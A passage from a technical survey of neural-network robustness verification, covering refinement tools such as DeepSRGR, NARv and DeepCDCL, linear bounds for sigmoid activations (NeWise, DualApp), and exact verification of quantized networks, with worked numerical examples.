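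### DeepSymbol and PRODeep

In 2020 the group released PRODeep (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a platform for comparing robustness verifiers. It includes methods based on constraint solving, abstraction and optimisation, and its modular structure lets users swap one for another, much as in SOCRATES.

In *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) used PRODeep to implement an extended version of the method, which they now called DeepSymbol. They combined it with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change. If no class score can change by more than L per unit of distance, and the winning class leads by m, then no input closer than m/(2L) can change the decision. Because one constant serves every image, this test can quickly settle the easy cases in a large batch. It also handles distance measures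 for which a box fits the set of permitted inputs poorly. For example, if the limit applies to the sum of all pixel changes in an image of n pixels, the smallest box around the permitted set has n! times the volume of that set.

DeepSymbol helps reduce the Lipschitz constant. A ReLU's slope can be anything from 0 to 1 in general, but a stable neuron has a slope of exactly 0 or 1 over the whole input set. Using that exact slope gives a smaller constant for the set, which lets the analysis prove robustness over larger distances.

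Linear relaxation still uses the rule for stable neurons, though it is unclear whether anyone still runs DeepSymbol or PRODeep in 2026. For a stable neuron, the upper and lower lines coincide and equal either the incoming expression or zero, as in symbolic propagation. Current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN compute linear bounds of this kind. The ISCAS group had adopted DeepPoly's bounds by 2020, when it began to work on false alarms like the −0.5 above.

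## Ruling out false alarms by refinement

DeepPoly's lower bound of −0.5 on y₂ − y₁ in the small network is a false alarm. It comes from a spurious region, a part of an over-approximation that seems to break the property but no real input reaches. Abstraction refinement tightens the over-approximation there and checks the property again.

In model checking, a single false counterexample usually guides the refinement. In their 2020 paper, Yang and colleagues use the whole spurious region instead, because a concrete counterexample is hard to construct from DeepPoly's output. The region is easy to write down, since DeepPoly's description and the negated property are both lists of linear inequalities. Linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can therefore handle both at once. The group built this idea into a tool named DeepSRGR.

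### One round on the small network

A counterexample in the small network would need y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. DeepPoly has already shown that y₂ − y₁ is at least x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 1.5 for every permitted input. Any counterexample must therefore make this expression zero or negative, which simplifies to

x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3

Within the square of permitted inputs, this inequality holds only in the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −2/3), which covers 1/24 of the square. DeepPoly's first run has already proved the property everywhere else.

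Linear programming then finds the range, inside the triangle, of each input and of the first neuron's incoming value z = x₁ − x₂. Now x₁ lies in [−1, 0] and x₂ in [−1, −2/3]. At the corners z equals 0, 1 and −1/3, so its range shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1].

DeepPoly runs again with these ranges. The upper line for the ReLU now joins (−1/3, 0) to (1, 1), which gives y₁ ≤ 0.75z + 0.25. Therefore

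y₂ − y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.25 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25

On the smaller box this is lowest at (−1, −1), where it equals 0.25. Yang and colleagues report the same ranges and the same bound. No input in the triangle can give y₂ ≤ y₁, so the property holds. The proof needed no case split, although the first neuron is still unstable at the end.

### The full algorithm

A digit classifier has nine wrong classes, so DeepPoly may leave up to nine possible spurious regions. For each wrong class that DeepPoly cannot exclude, DeepSRGR does the following:

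1. It adds to DeepPoly's description the condition that the wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one.
2. If no point satisfies all the inequalities, the region is empty and DeepSRGR moves on to the next class.
3. Otherwise, linear programming finds the smallest and largest value of every input and every unstable neuron. Neurons whose range no longer crosses zero become stable.
4. DeepPoly runs again with the new ranges. If it still cannot exclude the class, the next round begins.

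If DeepSRGR cannot exclude a region within five rounds, it returns "unknown". It never reports a violation, because the remaining region may contain a real counterexample or may just be hard to exclude. The tool starts with the wrong class whose DeepPoly bound is closest to a proof, since its region is probably the smallest. Each class it excludes adds an inequality that shrinks the regions of the remaining classes.

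More rounds do not always give a tighter description. For an unstable ReLU with incoming value z, DeepPoly uses either 0 or z as the lower bound, whichever leaves the smaller area. When z ranges over [−2, 1], it chooses 0, which allows an output of 0 at z = 1. When z ranges over [−2, 3], it chooses z, which rules that point out. A smaller range can therefore produce a description containing points that the description from the larger range excludes, and the rounds may not settle on one result. Yang and colleagues prove that the rounds can approach only a finite number of limits. The method is sound whether or not the rounds settle, because every description contains all the real points of the region.

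### What the extra rounds gained

The group compared DeepSRGR with DeepPoly on seven fully connected digit classifiers with 120 to 3,000 hidden neurons. For three images per network, they searched for the largest distance at which each tool could prove local robustness. DeepSRGR's distance was larger in all 21 cases, by about 10 to 38 per cent. The gain was greatest on the smallest network, where the distance for one image rose from 0.034 to 0.047, and least on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, where the distance for one image rose from 0.021 to 0.023.

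In another test, the group fixed a difficult distance for each of four networks and tried to prove robustness for 50 images.

| Hidden neurons | Distance | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | Average time, DeepSRGR | Longest time, DeepSRGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 13 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 600 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 28 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 1,200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 1.7 hours | 6.4 hours |
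| 1,800 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 2.5 hours | 17.2 hours |

Across the four networks, DeepSRGR proved 127 of the 200 properties and DeepPoly proved 72, but DeepSRGR was much slower. A DeepPoly run on the 1,800-neuron network took at most 100 seconds, according to the conference version by Yang and colleagues, while DeepSRGR averaged two and a half hours on a server running up to 96 processes at once.

Raising the limit on rounds hardly helped. Of the 15 images that DeepSRGR had failed to prove on the 300-neuron network, it proved two with 20 rounds and no others with 50. In the regions that remained, no neuron became stable after the ninth round. Some of the remaining images may have real counterexamples, which no refinement can remove. The group did not run a complete verifier, which could have settled whether they do.

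The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Yang and colleagues ignored rounding errors because linear programming that accounts for them was too slow for their experiments. Several of the researchers had criticised other verifiers for taking the same shortcut.

### A bound on the share of inputs that fail

A user may accept a network that misclassifies a tiny share of the permitted inputs. Quantitative verification computes or bounds that share, and DeepSRGR can do this with little extra work. When DeepSRGR cannot exclude a region, it records the volume of the box formed by the input ranges from the linear programs. Adding these volumes over all the wrong classes and dividing by the volume of the input set gives an upper bound on the misclassified share.

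If DeepSRGR had stopped on the small network after computing the new ranges, the remaining box would have had an area of 1/3, out of 4 for the whole square, so at most 1/12 of the inputs could have violated the property. The triangle inside the box has half the box's area, but finding the exact volume of such a shape is very hard when the network has many inputs. Yang and colleagues rejected random estimates because those might not be sound.

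They tested the extension on three of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, at distances 0.02 to 0.06 beyond the largest that DeepPoly could prove. Both tools first cut the input set into 32 pieces. DeepPoly's upper limit on the share of failing inputs was the proportion of pieces it could not prove, so a whole piece counted as failing even if only a small part of it was hard to prove. DeepSRGR's limit was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90 per cent of the cases, and less than a tenth in more than 75 per cent. The experiments do not cover image networks, which have far more inputs.

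### Trying the likeliest counterexample first

DeepSRGR starts with the wrong class that is easiest to exclude, which makes sense for a tool that can only prove properties. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) also splits the problem into one subproblem per wrong class, but begins with the class most likely to yield a counterexample, because the search can stop once it finds one.

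The hard part is guessing the right class. The researchers found that the class with the second-highest score on the original image is not always the easiest to reach, so they introduced a measure called label affinity. They compute it from ranges found by symbolic interval propagation, the technique in ReluVal. The team came from East China Normal University, ShanghaiTech and Huawei's research arm in Singapore. Several members had published an earlier version in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

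Guo and colleagues added the method to four existing verifiers: MIPVerify (which uses mixed-integer programming), Neurify (the successor to ReluVal), DeepZ (which uses zonotopes) and DeepPoly. They compared each with its original version on eight datasets and report speed-ups of up to 218 times at distances they consider reasonable. Reordering the subproblems does not affect soundness or completeness, but it saves no time when the network is robust, because the verifier must still check every class.

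The split by class also lets a user limit verification to the dangerous classes. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable but mistaking a dog for a car is not.

### Shrinking the network

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, make the network smaller instead of changing the bounds. The team, from Shenzhen University and ShanghaiTech, included Fu Song. To check that an output y never exceeds c, their tool, NARv, builds a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds c, neither does the original's.

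NARv first has to know in which direction each hidden neuron pushes the output. It copies neurons so that raising any one of them either always raises the output or always lowers it, which at most doubles the size of the network. It then shrinks the result with two operations:

- Merging replaces two neurons of the same kind with one. If both raise the output, the new neuron takes the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of their weights on each outgoing one.
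- Freezing replaces a neuron with a constant, which is its upper limit if it raises the output and its lower limit if it lowers it.

At each step NARv applies the operation that loses the least accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the original network returns 5 for one input, the network with two merged neurons returns 15, and the one with a frozen neuron returns 7.

In the running example, the property y₂ > y₁ means y₁ − y₂ must stay below 0. The first neuron raises this difference, so freezing it sets y₁ to its upper limit, 2. At the input (−1, −1), the difference in the frozen network is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, an apparent violation. In the original network it is −0.5, so the counterexample is false and NARv has to refine the frozen network.

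NARv refines by splitting a merged neuron or restoring a frozen one, and chooses the step that regains the most accuracy at the false counterexample. Some orders of these steps would produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original, so NARv keeps a graph of which steps depend on others. NARv is closer than DeepSRGR to the classic method for software, because a single counterexample guides each refinement.

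Planet and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did the verification. NARv cut Marabou's running time by up to 86.3 per cent and Planet's by up to 78.0 per cent on benchmarks that included the aircraft networks, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. It was also 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the tool from *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), which introduced neuron merging. The older method sorts neurons into four groups and merges only within a group, while NARv needs only two groups and so has more pairs to choose from. Another tool from researchers at ShanghaiTech, Shenzhen and Birkbeck in London, *CLEVEREST*, speeds up the same kind of loop with adversarial attacks, which find some counterexamples without calling the verifier.

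Developers can also make a network easier to verify by adding a penalty during training for neurons whose range crosses zero. A complete verifier then needs fewer splits, and DeepSRGR solves fewer linear programs. The approach predates the current verifiers, and *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) cites earlier work on training for ReLU stability. This kind of training cannot help with a network that someone else has already trained, and the penalty may reduce accuracy.

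### Learning from dead ends

Branch and bound can waste time by reaching the same contradiction in many branches. Modern solvers for logic puzzles avoid this with clause learning. When a combination of choices fails, the solver looks for a smaller combination within it that is already impossible and records a rule, or clause, that excludes it. The solver then skips every other branch that contains the smaller combination.

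*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from ISCAS with a co-author at Liverpool, applies conflict-driven clause learning to neural networks. Each choice in the search sets a ReLU as active or inactive. Finding a small combination of choices that is impossible takes a lot of linear programming, so DeepCDCL does this in separate threads while others continue the search with Marabou. The threads share the rules they find.

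The paper traces one proof on a network with two layers of 256 neurons. DeepCDCL first learned that neuron a could not be active, and then that a could not be inactive while neuron b was active, so b had to be inactive. It next learned that a third neuron, c, could not be active while b was inactive. Finally, it found that a and c could not both be inactive, which ruled out every remaining case and proved the property. DeepCDCL visited 17 states in this search, compared with 179 for Marabou.

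Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL only with Marabou, giving both tools 20 threads. On the digit classifiers, DeepCDCL proved four properties that Marabou did not, and was 1,478 times faster on one problem. But it found six fewer counterexamples, because a thread that enters a branch with no counterexamples stays there until it has proved there are none. The paper also reports 47 more proofs and two more counterexamples than Marabou, apparently on the aircraft networks. Planet had already used clause learning in 2017, and *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) had made it the basis of NeuralSAT. The ISCAS experiments do not show whether DeepCDCL improves on either tool.

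A finished verification can also help when the network's weights later change slightly, for example because someone has repaired a fault. In *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) present DeepInc, a solver that reuses the search tree from the old network. If the old search found a counterexample, DeepInc searches the same branch first, then the unexplored branches closest to it. If the old search proved that a branch contains no counterexample, DeepInc checks whether that proof still holds and searches the branch again only if it doesn't.

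The group tested DeepInc on five aircraft networks, changing the weights at random by up to 5 per cent. DeepInc was faster than running Marabou from scratch in 81 per cent of cases, and Marabou took about twice as long in total. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the old arguments that a branch was empty still held. None of the weight changes altered the answer to any property, which made the test easier in one respect. DeepInc requires the new network to have the same structure as the old one, so it cannot yet speed up a loop like NARv's, which adds neurons at every refinement. The group names speeding up such loops as a goal.

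### Linear programming and graphics processors

The main objection to DeepSRGR is that it solves too many linear programs to compete with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs). It solves two for each input and each unstable neuron, to find its smallest and largest values. For one image on the 1,800-neuron network, DeepPoly left 987 neurons unstable. With 784 pixels, that makes about 3,500 linear programs in the first round for each wrong class, and up to about 100,000 over the 29 rounds this image needed. Each program also grows with the network. The average time rose more than elevenfold from the 300-neuron network to the 1,800-neuron one.

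In DeepInc, the group solves fewer linear programs by using them to tighten only the input ranges. DeepPoly then computes the other ranges. This loses some precision and takes two programs per input, which is ten for an aircraft network with five inputs but 1,568 for an image with 784 pixels.

GPU verifiers mostly avoid linear programming. Liu and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN computes bounds on a GPU and uses Lagrange multipliers to account for the constraints that each split adds. A multiplier moves a constraint into the expression to be bounded, as the triangle from the small network illustrates. To find an upper limit on z = x₁ − x₂ there, choose any β ≥ 0 and take

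x₁ − x₂ − β(x₁ + 3x₂ + 3)

Inside the triangle the bracket is never positive, so this expression is at least z. Its maximum over the whole square, which is easy to compute, is therefore an upper limit on z. The limit is 2 with β = 0, 1.5 with β = 0.5, and 1 with β = 1, the same as linear programming gives. A poor choice of β makes the limit looser but never wrong, so a verifier can improve β in small steps and stop at any time. The computation uses only additions and multiplications, which a GPU can do for thousands of cases at once.

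The objection therefore applies more to DeepSRGR's solver than to its central idea, since multipliers can handle a negated property just as they handle a split, but it is still a serious objection to the tool. *nnenum* (2021), which presents a verifier that combines fast over-approximations with splits on ReLUs, reports that applying abstraction refinement directly to networks made verification slower, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. The verifier needed careful optimisation before it outperformed the others on the aircraft networks. The evidence on speed is indirect, because Yang and colleagues compared DeepSRGR only with DeepPoly, and DeepCDCL and DeepInc only with Marabou. DeepSRGR's largest test network had 3,000 hidden neurons, and its results give no reason to prefer it to a GPU verifier if one is available.

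## Linear bounds for sigmoid-like activations

Splitting a ReLU into its two cases removes all approximation error, because each case is a straight line. S-shaped activation functions have no straight segments, so splitting the input range makes their linear bounds tighter but never exact. How much a verifier can prove therefore depends heavily on which lines it uses to bound each curve. The most common of these functions is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input z grows. Tanh is a shifted and rescaled sigmoid, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

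Min Zhang's group at East China Normal University has studied how to choose the pair of lines that bound a sigmoid-like activation from above and below. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines what makes one pair better than another. A second project used test inputs to choose better lines.

### A tangent and a chord

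When z is between 0 and 2, the sigmoid bends downwards, so the chord from z = 0 to z = 2 lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. The chord is 0.5 + 0.190z. The tangent at z = 1 is 0.535 + 0.197z, and the tangent at z = 2 is 0.671 + 0.105z.

| | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chord (lower bound) | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.881 |
| Sigmoid | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Tangent at 1 (upper bound) | 0.535 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
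| Tangent at 2 (upper bound) | 0.671 | 0.776 | 0.881 |

The tangent at 1 leaves about a quarter as much area between the line and the curve as the tangent at 2 does. But it allows outputs up to 0.928, which the neuron never produces, while the tangent at 2 gives the correct maximum of 0.881.

If z ranges over [−2, 2], the chord crosses the curve at 0 and bounds it on neither side, so both bounds must be tangents. The upper tangent must not fall below the curve at z = −2. The leftmost tangent that meets this condition touches the curve near z = 0.92 and passes through its end point at −2. This line, 0.527 + 0.204z, leaves the smallest area between the upper bound and the curve. The rightmost choice is the tangent at z = 2. The lower bounds are mirror images of these.

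### Earlier choices of line

CROWN uses the tangent at the middle of the range as one of its bounds. VeriNet, a verifier that Henriksen and Lomuscio published in 2020, picks the lines that minimize the area between its two bounds. DeepCert, which Yiting Wu and Min Zhang published in 2021, also minimizes this area for ranges like [−2, 2], but when one bound is the chord, it uses the tangent parallel to the chord as the other.

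*Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2019), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, introduced an earlier tool that later papers call RobustVerifier. It uses a Taylor expansion to approximate the curve by its tangent at the middle of the range, turning verification into a linear program. This tangent fits badly over a wide range. On [−2, 2] it is 0.5 + 0.25z, which misses the sigmoid by 0.119 at both ends. Two bounds with that slope would have to be 0.238 apart, whereas the smallest-area lines are 0.055 apart.

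Zhang and colleagues compared VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier on 20 sigmoid networks. For 100 images per network, they computed the certified radius, the largest distance at which a tool can prove local robustness. RobustVerifier had the smallest average radius on all 20. VeriNet had the largest on 13 and DeepCert on the other seven, usually by less than 3 per cent. The researchers concluded that no existing definition of a tight bound reliably led to better proofs.

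### Tightest at a neuron and tightest at the output

One of their examples shows why. Two sigmoid neurons, p and q, receive the sum and difference of two inputs that each range over [−1, 1], so both incoming values range over [−2, 2]. The network's decision stays the same if one output score always exceeds the other, and the figures in the paper correspond to a score difference of 7p − q.

This difference is smallest where p's incoming value is −2. Both inputs are then −1, so their difference, q's incoming value, is 0. The true minimum is 7 × 0.119 − 0.5 = 0.334, which means the property holds. The bounds depend on the lines:

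| Lower line for p | Upper line for q | Lower bound on 7p − q |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest area | Smallest area | −0.075 |
| Tangent at the end of the range | Tangent at the end of the range | 0.164 |
| Tangent at the end of the range | Smallest area | 0.307 |

Zhang and colleagues give −0.079 and 0.177 for the first two, apparently because they rounded the coefficients. The lines with the smallest area are the tightest at each neuron by VeriNet's measure, but they fail to prove the property because they are loose at the end of the range, where p has its worst case, and p counts seven times. For q, the worst case is in the middle, where the smallest-area line fits best. The best line for a neuron therefore depends on the weights that follow it and on what the other neurons do at the same input.

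The paper calls a set of lines network-wise tightest if no other set gives any output a higher guaranteed minimum or a lower guaranteed maximum. Finding such a set means choosing the lines for all neurons together. In a deep network, the lines in one layer also determine the ranges that the next layer's lines have to cover. This makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

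The problem is easier for networks with one hidden layer, because the ranges of the incoming values are known exactly. Zhang and colleagues search for the best tangent points by gradient descent, which found the combination in the last row of the table. On a digit classifier with one layer of 100 sigmoid neurons, the search gave an average certified radius of 0.0324, compared with 0.0250 for VeriNet, but took 0.40 seconds per image instead of 0.04.

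### Where NeWise is provably tightest

For deeper networks, the group built NeWise, which always uses tangents at the ends of the range, or a chord on one side where that is valid. This choice never overestimates a single neuron's output range. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is also network-wise tightest if the weights meet two conditions:

- In the first layer, the weights that leave any one input all have the same sign.
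- In all later layers, no weight is negative.

Under these conditions, raising an input either raises every neuron or lowers every neuron, so all neurons reach their lowest values at the same corner of the input set. At that corner, each incoming value is at the end of its range, where NeWise's tangents touch the curve, so the lines introduce no error.

The theorem is correct, but the exact range of every output in such a network is already easy to compute by running the two opposite corners through it. Local robustness depends on the difference between two outputs, and the minus sign violates the second condition. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that NeWise is the best choice for a verifier that bounds the difference directly, as in the example with p and q.

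The conditions also limit what a network can learn. The group's networks with non-negative weights reached about 90 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 85 per cent on pictures of clothing, but only about 40 per cent on small colour photographs. Zhang and colleagues say such networks are useful for detecting malware and spam.

The group reimplemented the three competing methods in Python, so the results compare the linear bounds rather than complete tools. The table shows average certified radii for five of the sigmoid networks.

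| Network | Weights | NeWise | DeepCert | VeriNet | RobustVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 4 layers of 100 | non-negative | 0.0312 | 0.0188 | 0.0194 | 0.0159 |
| Digits, convolutional, 12,300 neurons | non-negative | 0.0968 | 0.0788 | 0.0778 | 0.0699 |
| Digits, convolutional, 14,570 neurons | mixed | 0.1191 | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.0685 |
| Colour photographs, convolutional, 17,110 neurons | mixed | 0.0229 | 0.0224 | 0.0223 | 0.0212 |
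| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | mixed | 0.0685 | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0665 |

NeWise had the largest average radius on every network with non-negative weights, as one would expect from the theorem. Among networks with mixed weights, it had the largest radius on all 11 convolutional networks but fell behind DeepCert and VeriNet on the nine fully connected ones, typically by about 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are closer to meeting the conditions because their neurons share weights, but they did not test this.

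The abstract reports improvements of up to 251 per cent in certified bounds. That figure is for the standard deviation of the radii across images, which the group treats as a sign of sensitivity to the input. The largest gain in the average radius was 208 per cent over RobustVerifier, from 0.0010 to 0.0032, on a tanh network with non-negative weights.

### Estimating the true range with test inputs

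All these methods draw their lines over a range that is exact in the first hidden layer but overestimated in later layers, where it depends on the lines drawn in earlier ones. Loose lines widen the ranges in the next layer, which then require even looser lines. In one small example with two hidden layers, the ranges in the second layer were 15 and 21 per cent too wide, and the output ranges were 72 per cent too wide.

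This example comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, an early version of a paper that Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) published as *A Tale of Two Approximations*. Their tool, also called DualApp, keeps two ranges for every neuron. Ordinary bound propagation supplies one that is too wide, and test inputs supply one that is usually too narrow. The tool has two ways to find the narrow range:

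- It can run 1,000 random permitted inputs through the network and record the lowest and highest incoming value at each neuron.
- It can follow the gradient for each neuron, taking one step from the original input to lower the neuron's value and one step to raise it. Steps of 0.45 times the permitted distance worked best.

DualApp then tries the tangent at the end of the narrow range. Suppose bound propagation gives [−2, 2] and the samples reach only [−1, 1]. The tool takes the tangent at z = 1, 0.535 + 0.197z, and checks whether it stays above the curve on all of [−2, 2]. At −2 the line is at 0.141 and the curve at 0.119, so the line is valid. If the input never exceeds 1, the neuron's output is at most 0.731. The line gives exactly this bound at z = 1, while NeWise's tangent at 2 gives 0.776.

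The method stays sound because DualApp uses the samples only to propose a line, which it then checks over the wide range. If an unsampled input brings the incoming value to 1.7, the line is at 0.869 and the curve at 0.846, so the bound still holds but is less tight. If the samples had reached only 0.6, the tangent there would fall to 0.051 at −2, below the curve, so DualApp would reject it and use the smallest-area tangent through the end point instead.

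In some formulas in the 2022 version, this fallback line passes through an endpoint of the narrow range. Such a line could cross the curve outside that range, so it would not be a sound bound. The argument requires the endpoint of the wide range, so this is probably a misprint.

Wu and colleagues tested DualApp on 84 networks trained on digits, clothing and colour photographs. Their main results cover 17 sigmoid networks with 100 images each. The sampling version had a larger average radius than NeWise, DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier on 16 of the 17 networks. The exception was an eight-layer convolutional network trained on clothing images, where NeWise reached 0.1455 and DualApp 0.1412.

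The advertised improvement of up to 71 per cent is relative to RobustVerifier, the weakest of the four. DualApp's gain over the best competitor on each network was between 0.2 and 4.2 per cent on 15 of the 17 networks, and 19 per cent on one. The researchers describe the extra running time as small, but the sampling version took roughly 3 to 17 times as long as the other tools on all but the smallest network. The gradient version was slower still, though it gave larger radii than the sampling version on all 16 networks where the researchers compared them.

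### Tuning the lines and splitting the curve

NeWise and DualApp both choose each line once, by a fixed rule. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) makes the lines adjustable. Its method, α-sig, rotates the upper and lower lines around the sigmoid while it optimises the bound on the network's output, so each neuron can get the line that suits its role in that bound, as p and q did in the last row of the table.

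A verifier can also split the range of a curved neuron, much as it splits a ReLU. After a split at 0, the sigmoid bends in only one direction on each side, so a chord can serve as one of the bounding lines. Halving a short range cuts the gap between the lines to roughly a quarter. In the example with p and q, the smallest-area lines gave a lower bound of −0.075. Splitting p's range at 0 raises the bound on the worst piece to −0.021, and another split at −1 raises it to 0.228, which proves the property. The gap never closes completely, so such a verifier may run forever if the true minimum is exactly zero.

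Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, turned this into a general method, GenBaB. A ReLU has an obvious splitting point at 0, but other nonlinearities may not, so GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. It chooses the next neuron to split by using the linear bounds to estimate how much each split would help. It also handles calculations other than neural networks, such as the equations for power flow in an electricity grid.

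GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2023 and 2024. The NeWise and DualApp experiments compared only fixed rules for choosing one pair of lines per neuron, without tuned lines or branch and bound. They did not test CROWN or DeepPoly directly, although some of the networks came from DeepPoly's collection. DualApp's gain of a few per cent over its best competitors therefore does not show how it would compare with a verifier that can keep splitting until it finds a proof. Its bounds could still help such a verifier, because a better first bound can reduce the number of splits, but each one requires running test inputs through the network.

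## Exact verification of quantized networks

DeepPoly, NeWise and most other verifiers analyze networks that compute with real numbers. Networks on small devices are often quantized, which means they store their weights and activations as small integers instead of floating-point numbers and compute with those integers to save memory and energy. Tesla designed the driving computer in its cars for 8-bit quantized networks, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) note in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. Yedi Zhang, Fu Song and their co-authors in Shanghai and Singapore have built verifiers that check the integer computation itself.

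### Scaling, rounding and clamping

A quantization scheme has two main settings, the total number of bits Q and the number of bits F after the binary point. It turns a real number u into the integer

û = clamp(round(2^F · u), L, U)

Clamping replaces anything below L with L and anything above U with U. For signed numbers, L is −2^(Q−1) and U is 2^(Q−1) − 1, and for unsigned numbers, L is 0 and U is 2^Q − 1. The integer û represents the number û/2^F. With Q = 4 and F = 2, for example, 1.2345 becomes round(4.938) = 5, which represents 1.25. With these settings, the scheme can represent only multiples of 0.25, up to 1.75 for signed numbers.

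A hidden neuron multiplies its integer inputs by integer weights, adds up the products, and scales the sum down by a power of two. It then rounds the result and clamps it between 0 and an upper limit U. Clamping at 0 has the same effect as a ReLU, but a ReLU has no upper limit.

A property proved for a real-valued network may not hold after the network is quantized. For example, a network that accepts an input when the score 0.6x − 0.5 is positive accepts x = 1, where the score is 0.1. Quantizing in steps of 0.25 rounds the weight 0.6 to 0.5 and leaves the constant and the input unchanged, so the score falls to 0 and the network no longer accepts x = 1. Rounding can also make a false property true. A network with the score 0.4x − 0.85 rejects x = 2, where the score is −0.05, but its quantized version, with the score 0.5x − 0.75, accepts x = 2 with a score of 0.25.

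Mirco Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner had already found such discrepancies in networks used in practice. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three also showed robustness need not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits when weights are rounded after training. A network may therefore be robust at 6 bits but not at 8, or the reverse, so a proof for one bit width does not cover another.

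### Is the integer problem harder?

A verifier can handle a ReLU exactly by splitting it into two linear cases. A quantized neuron with 6-bit output is a step function with up to 64 levels, so determining its output exactly may take many more cases. The number of possible inputs is finite but far too large to test them all.

The problem also seemed harder in theory. Henzinger and colleagues at IST Austria proved the PSPACE-hardness result mentioned in the first section, for properties that refer to individual bits. Their proof starts from logical formulas that contain "for every" and "there is", such as "for every a there is a b such that exactly one of a and b is true". Proving this formula requires a table of the right b for each a, which is true when a is false and false when a is true.

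The proof packs this table into the bits of one number. One part of the network always outputs 01, the two values of a side by side. Another part takes any two-bit input, which represents a proposed table for b. The property compares the two numbers bit by bit, and the formula is true if some input passes the comparison at every position. Here the input 10 passes. With k variables under "for every", each number needs 2^k bits.

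The problem statement is short only because it gives the width of the numbers in binary. A width of 2²⁰ bits takes 21 binary digits to write, although no chip computes with numbers that wide. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) examined how much the complexity of verification depends on writing the width this way. Two of them had earlier closed the gaps in the NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks.

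Verification is NP-complete when the weights are already in their final integer format, even for properties about individual bits. It is in NP because a counterexample is a short list of small integers that can be checked by running the network once. The hardness part of the older proof still applies because its building blocks need only the constants 0, ½ and 1, which every reasonable format can represent. Verification becomes PSPACE-complete when the problem instance consists of a real-valued network, a separate bit width and a bit-level property. That result covers fixed-point numbers, but the exact complexity for general floating-point numbers is still open.

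Alsmann and colleagues say that readers have widely misunderstood the 2020 result, and they attribute the extra hardness to the richer language for properties. Henzinger and colleagues had attributed it to the quantized networks and used it to explain why verifiers for such networks lagged behind those for real-valued ones. That explanation fails for 6-bit and 8-bit networks, because the 2026 analysis is the relevant one for them. In practice, though, a neuron with 64 steps can still take much more work than a ReLU.

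### Formulas over bits

The first exact verifiers for networks with several bits per number used a method from software and hardware verification. They represent every number as a string of bits and give the whole network to an SMT solver that reasons about such strings. Henzinger and colleagues made the formulas smaller. They used interval abstract interpretation to find each neuron's range, then removed the branches of the clamping function that this range rules out. They also gave each variable only as many bits as its range requires and reused multiplications, for example by shifting 3x one bit to get 6x.

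The researchers tested the method on a digit classifier that used 6-bit numbers and had hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 52,650 parameters. The task was to verify local robustness when each pixel may change by 1 to 4 brightness levels. The earlier encoding solved 115 of 391 problems, and the improved one solved 318. Almost all of the gain came from removing impossible branches. Without this step, the improved encoding solved 88 problems, whereas switching off either of the other two simplifications lowered the total by at most three.

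### One neuron in QVIP

QVIP replaces the bit strings with integer linear constraints, which a standard optimiser can solve. Its developers, who included Song, Min Zhang and Jun Sun, worked at ShanghaiTech, East China Normal University, Birkbeck in London and Singapore Management University. The encoding generalises an earlier one for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are only −1 or +1.

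The paper's running example has a neuron with integer weights 9 and −20, which stand for 0.5625 and −1.25. Before rounding, its value is

z = (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16

Suppose the input is (10, 2) and each coordinate may change by 1. Then x₁ lies between 9 and 11 and x₂ between 1 and 3, so z lies between 1.31 and 4.94, and the rounded output y must be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. QVIP introduces a variable for each possible output, v₁ to v₅, and allows each to be only 0 or 1. Four constraints then describe the neuron:

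v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ = 1

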